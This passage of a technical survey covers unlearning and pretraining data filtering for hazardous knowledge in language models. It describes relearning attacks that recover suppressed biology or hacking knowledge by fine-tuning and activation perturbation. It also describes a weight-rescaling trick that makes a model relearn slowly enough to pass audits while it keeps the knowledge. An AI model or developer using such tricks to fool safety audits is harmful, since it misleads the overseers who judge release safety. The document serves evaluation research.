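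The choice of text matters as much as the settings. In the TOFU experiment, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, an auditor who fine-tuned only on other facts about the forgotten authors would have recovered nothing and passed a model that still held the names. The timing of the measurement can also decide the result. Yoon and colleagues saw recovery rise and fall during fine-tuning, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak.

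Some defences may work only by making relearning slow. Xiao and colleagues explain CIR's success this way. In their simplified account, the part of the change made by unlearning that survives t steps of fine-tuning along a given direction is

(1 − ηλ)^t

where η is the step size and λ measures how sharply the relearning loss curves in that direction. CIR concentrates its changes where λ is small. If ηλ is 0.001, about 90 per cent of the change survives 100 steps, but less than 1 per cent survives 5,000. A test of 100 steps would pass the model, and a patient attacker would succeed.

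Xiao and colleagues argue that their method does more than slow relearning. They say the minor directions encode details particular to each text, so fine-tuning on other texts doesn't push consistently towards the old values. The pushes cancel out, and more steps don't help. This is plausible, but it relies on the same simplified model and on the attacker having only related text. They also note that some of their runs went past the point of highest accuracy, which is some evidence that further passes over the same questions would have added little. It doesn't show what a larger and more varied collection would do.

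Splitting the facts into T and V works when suppression covers many facts at once, because lifting it for T then lifts it for V. If a method hid each fact separately, in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on T might not recover V. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limitation and built a model to test how serious it is. They taught Llama random birth years using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn the years for some people. The model therefore had to hide some birth years while still giving others. Its accuracy on the hidden ones was 35 per cent, and fine-tuning quickly raised it to 83 per cent. The frozen layers still held the knowledge, so this recovery shows that the test can find facts hidden person by person. It remains uncertain how well this result applies to hiding that arises naturally.

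Control models like Kaleem's are the best way to address most of these doubts. Before trusting a failed recovery, the auditor should run the same test, with the same data and budget, on a model that suppresses the knowledge and on one that never had it. Suppose the test recovers the knowledge from 90 per cent of models known to suppress it and falsely indicates suppression in 5 per cent of models that never had it. If the auditor initially thinks removal and suppression are equally likely, a failed recovery lowers the probability of suppression from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent.

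That figure is only as reliable as the 90 per cent success rate it is based on. An auditor can measure this rate only on existing ways of hiding knowledge, and a new defence may hide it differently. Larger budgets help because they raise the level of effort an attacker would have to exceed. Where the facts are independent, the auditor can increase the budget without teaching the model the answers. However large the budget, a failed attack does not prove that the knowledge was removed, whereas a valid unlearning certificate limits every form of relearning.

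Slow relearning may still be useful to a developer who is about to publish a model. Deeb and Roger point out that safety does not strictly require removal. If bringing the knowledge back takes as much data and computation as teaching it to a model that never had it, the remaining traces are of little use to an attacker. A developer who makes that argument should state how much data and computation the test used and how much a never-taught model would need, since a defence that survives two passes of fine-tuning may fail on the third.

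## Models that never saw the hazardous data

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models without hazardous biology data to protect open models from misuse. Auditors can also use these models as the comparison that relearning tests need, to see how a model that was never taught the material behaves when tested.

### How the filtered models were built

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion, used in a final training stage, included more scientific and instructional material.

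The filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, which separates hazardous documents from those that merely use words like "pathogen". The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

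For the strongly filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues did not use the classifier and dropped everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in the final stage. A weakly filtered version had the same pretraining data, but in the final stage they used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents, so only 4.96 per cent were removed. Both versions' training data therefore lost a good deal of harmless biology. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

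For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training safeguard makes the model's activations on hazardous text point at right angles to their original direction. Some versions added latent adversarial training, in which the model trains while an optimiser disturbs its activations. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on multiple-choice biology questions, and filtering gave slightly lower ones when the evaluators scored each answer separately. Neither harmed general ability much.

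### Ten thousand steps of biology

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier post-training safeguards.

Fine-tuning on harmless data is a more informative test of removal. Training the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The circuit-broken models had therefore kept hazardous knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

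The resistance to biology texts has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. They also say that a better attack might have succeeded sooner.

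### What a model without the knowledge can still do

A filtered model can use hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked filtered models each question with and without the abstract. The models did well when they had the abstract. An auditor who tests a model with a search tool, or with long and helpful prompts, may therefore get correct answers from a model whose weights lack the facts.

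The circuit-broken models did badly even when the prompt included the abstract. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because the abstract contained the answer. Circuit breaking had impaired the models' ability to work with the subject at all, so an unlearned model that fails such open-book questions has undergone some form of suppression, though it may have lost knowledge too. After fine-tuning on the biology papers, though, every model the team tested could answer the open-book questions.

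In another attack, O'Brien and colleagues searched for a disturbance to the activations at five layers that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to other questions. It raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not their scores when each answer was presented separately. The researchers suspect that the disturbance gave the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

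Training on false information had a similar effect. The team tried to strengthen the filtering by training models on papers rewritten to be full of errors, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Training on errors should not teach a model the correct answers, so the models had probably become better at exploiting clues in the questions. Filtered models can therefore also serve as a control for attacks that don't involve relearning.

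### Comparing an unlearned model with its filtered twin

An unlearned model's filtered twin is a model of the same design and size that trained on filtered data. An auditor can fine-tune both on the same hazardous text until each matches the original, unfiltered model, and express the difference in speed as

head start = (tokens the filtered twin needs) / (tokens the unlearned model needs)

A head start well above 1 suggests that the unlearned model has kept something.

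*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that this comparison can reveal differences that don't appear in the models' outputs. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The result was the same when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division, and it held at every learning rate they tried.

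*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training data 254-million-parameter models needed to relearn biology from English Wikipedia. A model unlearned with RMU regained its original performance on biology articles after training on 13 million tokens of them. A model originally trained without those articles needed 85 million tokens to reach the same performance, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well needed 92 million. The models that had never seen the biology articles therefore needed about seven times as many tokens as the RMU model, which is strong evidence that RMU suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it.

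The size of the head start, and so how clean an unlearned model looks, depends on how thoroughly the twin's training data was filtered. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared RMU with twins whose data was filtered either by document or by token. For token filtering, a classifier picked out individual medical words and phrases, which were replaced with a blank. At the largest model size, RMU's head start was 1.5 over the document-filtered twin and 13 over the token-filtered one.

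Part of the reason is that a document filter leaves medical sentences in documents on other subjects, so its twin has learned some medicine. But if the filter is so strict that it also removes much of the related biology, the twin will lack the basics and learn medicine slowly, which will make the unlearned model's head start look too large.

Rathi and Radford also found that the RMU model began with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models but caught up sooner. A model's performance right after unlearning is therefore a poor predictor of how long the effect will last.

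### When relearning speed misleads

Slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is absent. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on text with most of the medical documents removed, but after every 50 ordinary steps they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. A model trained this way, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model on that kind of text, while a matching model trained on the filtered text without the ascent steps needed 0.10 million.

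The model trained to make medical documents less likely was 20 times slower to relearn them than a model that had never seen them. It would therefore have passed an audit that only required it to relearn no faster than a model trained on filtered data. But its weights may well depend on the content of those documents, and if so, it would fail the information definition of removal. Glarou and Jaggi did not test for this because their aim was to make relearning harder for an attacker.

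The filtered twin caught up after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, the length of perhaps 20 scientific papers, which is hardly enough to learn medicine. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so the twin may have caught up largely by learning the style of medical papers. Shilov and colleagues took both their training and test texts from Wikipedia, which left less style to learn, and their filtered models needed hundreds of times as much text. Other differences between the experiments may also contribute to this gap. A relearning test that measures answers to questions is less affected by style than one that measures loss on a new kind of text.

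Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found a way to change a model's relearning speed that takes little computation and leaves its outputs the same. A language model's attention heads calculate how much weight to give each earlier word by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If a developer multiplies the query weights by α and divides the key weights by α, these products stay the same, and so does every output. But gradient descent then behaves as if its steps were 1/α² times as large on the query weights and α² times as large on the key weights. For α = 8, those factors are 1/64 and 64.

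They tried this on the strongly filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues had published, fine-tuning each for 293 updates on WMDP's biology questions. The speeds are medians and the accuracies averages over three runs:

| Model | α | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions | Final accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 42.7% |
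| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 54.0% |

Rescaling the unfiltered model made it slower than the filtered one, and rescaling the filtered model made it as fast as the original unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering once an attacker takes the effect of rescaling into account.

That claim goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment used a short attack with plain gradient descent on multiple-choice questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific text for 10,000 steps. The held-out accuracies varied by 2 to 5 points between runs, and even the faster filtered model finished below the ordinary unfiltered one. Some of its gain may also come from getting better at multiple-choice tests.

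The result still shows a serious weakness in relearning tests. A developer could rescale an unlearned model's weights in one pass so that it relearns more slowly than a matching model trained on filtered data, even though all the hazardous knowledge remains. An attacker could reverse the rescaling just as easily. A fair test therefore has to search for the fastest attack on each model separately, varying the scaling as well as the learning rate.

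Fast relearning doesn't prove that a model retained the knowledge either. Rosati and colleagues constructed an artificial model that holds no information about the target and still learns it in a single step. A real unlearned model is unlikely to resemble this one. If it has the same design and training recipe as its twin that never saw the hazardous data, but relearns much faster, retained knowledge is the most plausible reason.

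### Confining the knowledge to removable parts

Pretraining a second model on filtered data takes a lot of compute, and the filter misses some hazardous text. Several groups have tried to get a similar result from one training run by directing hazardous knowledge into parameters that they can delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the basic technique of controlling which parts of the network each piece of training data can update.

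Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in every block for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only these reserved parameters. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. The resulting model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered model. The method took 5 or 6 per cent more computation than ordinary training to reach a given level of general knowledge.

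The method handles unlabelled text better than filtering does, because once the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change them too. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount.

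Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with a separate module for each hazardous subject. One set of modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module left a model that closely matched one trained on filtered data. The modular approach took a fifth of the compute needed to train the five filtered models used for comparison. After further training on about half a million tokens of the deleted subject, the model with the deleted module still did about as badly at that subject as the filtered model. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed an ordinary unlearning method. Half a million tokens is a small amount, and Roland and colleagues expect further training on more tokens to bring back part of the capability even in filtered models.

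They too tested incomplete labels. They measured what fraction of an ordinary training run an unmodified model would need to become as good at the unwanted subject as the model being tested. With half the data unlabelled, this was 0.60 for models with deleted modules and 0.85 for filtered models. A model trained on data from a filter that misses half the hazardous text is evidently a poor baseline for judging whether the knowledge is absent.

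The developer has to delete the reserved parameters from the published file. Roland and colleagues found that raising a module's strength from zero to one returned the model's knowledge of that module's subject to the normal level, so merely switching a module off would give no protection.

All these methods require control of pretraining from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead try to move knowledge that a finished model already has. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts:

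1. Copy the experts that hazardous text uses much more than ordinary text does, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training, with hazardous text changing only the new experts and ordinary text only the old ones.
3. Delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to what remains.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy by 48.4 points on WMDP's biology questions and by less than 3 points on MMLU. After 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent for the REX model and from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent for a version unlearned with RMU alone, close to the original model's 83.2 per cent.

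The comparison is less favourable to REX than it looks. Jin and colleagues describe reattaching the new experts before the fine-tuning and deleting them again afterwards, so anything hazardous that the model relearned could collect in those experts and be deleted with them. Someone who downloads the published model does not have these experts. The fine-tuning also used ordinary data, not hazardous text. REX may suit a developer who wants to keep improving a model without bringing the hazardous knowledge back, but its resistance to a deliberate attack remains uncertain. REX also leaves the attention layers and embeddings unchanged while it moves the knowledge, and these layers may hold some of that knowledge.

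### Copying behaviour into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean suggests another remedy. A model with random weights that learned only from the twin's outputs did not acquire the hidden head start. The same held when they replaced the twin with an ordinary unlearned model and trained a fresh model to reproduce its outputs, a process called distillation. Whatever the unlearned model's weights concealed did not pass through its outputs, so the fresh model relearned far more slowly than the unlearned one, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

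Training a fresh model costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α, which has nothing to do with the rescaling above, sets how much of the old model to discard. Distillation from the undamaged copy then restores the useful abilities. More damage made relearning slower and repair more expensive. At the strongest settings, the method matched filtering on the language and arithmetic tasks for 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It required labels for only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, because the distillation can use unlabelled text.

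The gains were smaller on WMDP. Lee and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and were able to distil on only 0.015 per cent as much text as was used to pretrain it. Relearning became slower, but MMLU scores fell by nearly 5 per cent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The better results come from small models and from skills, such as Korean, that are easy to separate from a model's other knowledge.

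### Kimi K3.1 Pro and what developers disclose

The models in these experiments are far smaller than those that companies now publish, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Constantin reports that cutting the hacking data lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test only from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent, so the cut eliminated about a sixth of the 57.5 points that the new training would otherwise have added.

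The remaining skill may already have been in the model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same pretrained base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning (practice on tasks with automatic rewards). If so, Moonshot could have removed material only from the later training, and the weights would still contain anything Kimi K3 had learned about attacks from web text. Better training could then have made the model better at using that knowledge.

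Hacking skill could also come from harmless data. Writing an exploit draws on reading unfamiliar code, finding mistakes and testing fixes, which coding models practise constantly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that come from a small set of documents, and hacking skill isn't that kind of knowledge. Even a narrow subject overlaps with the rest of the data. In one of Roland and colleagues' tests on children's stories, a model that had seen no stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model did 65 per cent of the way through its training. Models can also learn from stray passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English web pages.

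Moonshot's public account does not show which explanation is right. Maier describes it as an unusually frank launch post, not a technical report. Other companies have disclosed less. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

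Outsiders can measure what a released model can do, but to measure what filtering its training data contributed, they also need a version of the same model trained without the filter. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes one such capability test, run jointly on Kimi K3 by the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They used ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit writing from Carnegie Mellon University, and found the model well behind the leading American ones.

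For others to check its claim, a developer would need to state at which stage of training it filtered, what rule or classifier it used, what share of the data it removed, and how much hazardous text the filter missed in a hand-labelled sample. It would also need to name the tests and settings behind its scores and report how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues come close to this standard. They published their code and both the filtered and unfiltered models, and withheld only the data they removed.

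A company can't publish an unfiltered model that it considers dangerous. It could let a government institute test the filtered and unfiltered versions in confidence, or it could apply the same filter to a pair of small models, too weak to be a threat, and publish those. Outsiders could then run relearning tests on models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, although the filter might affect small models differently from the full model.
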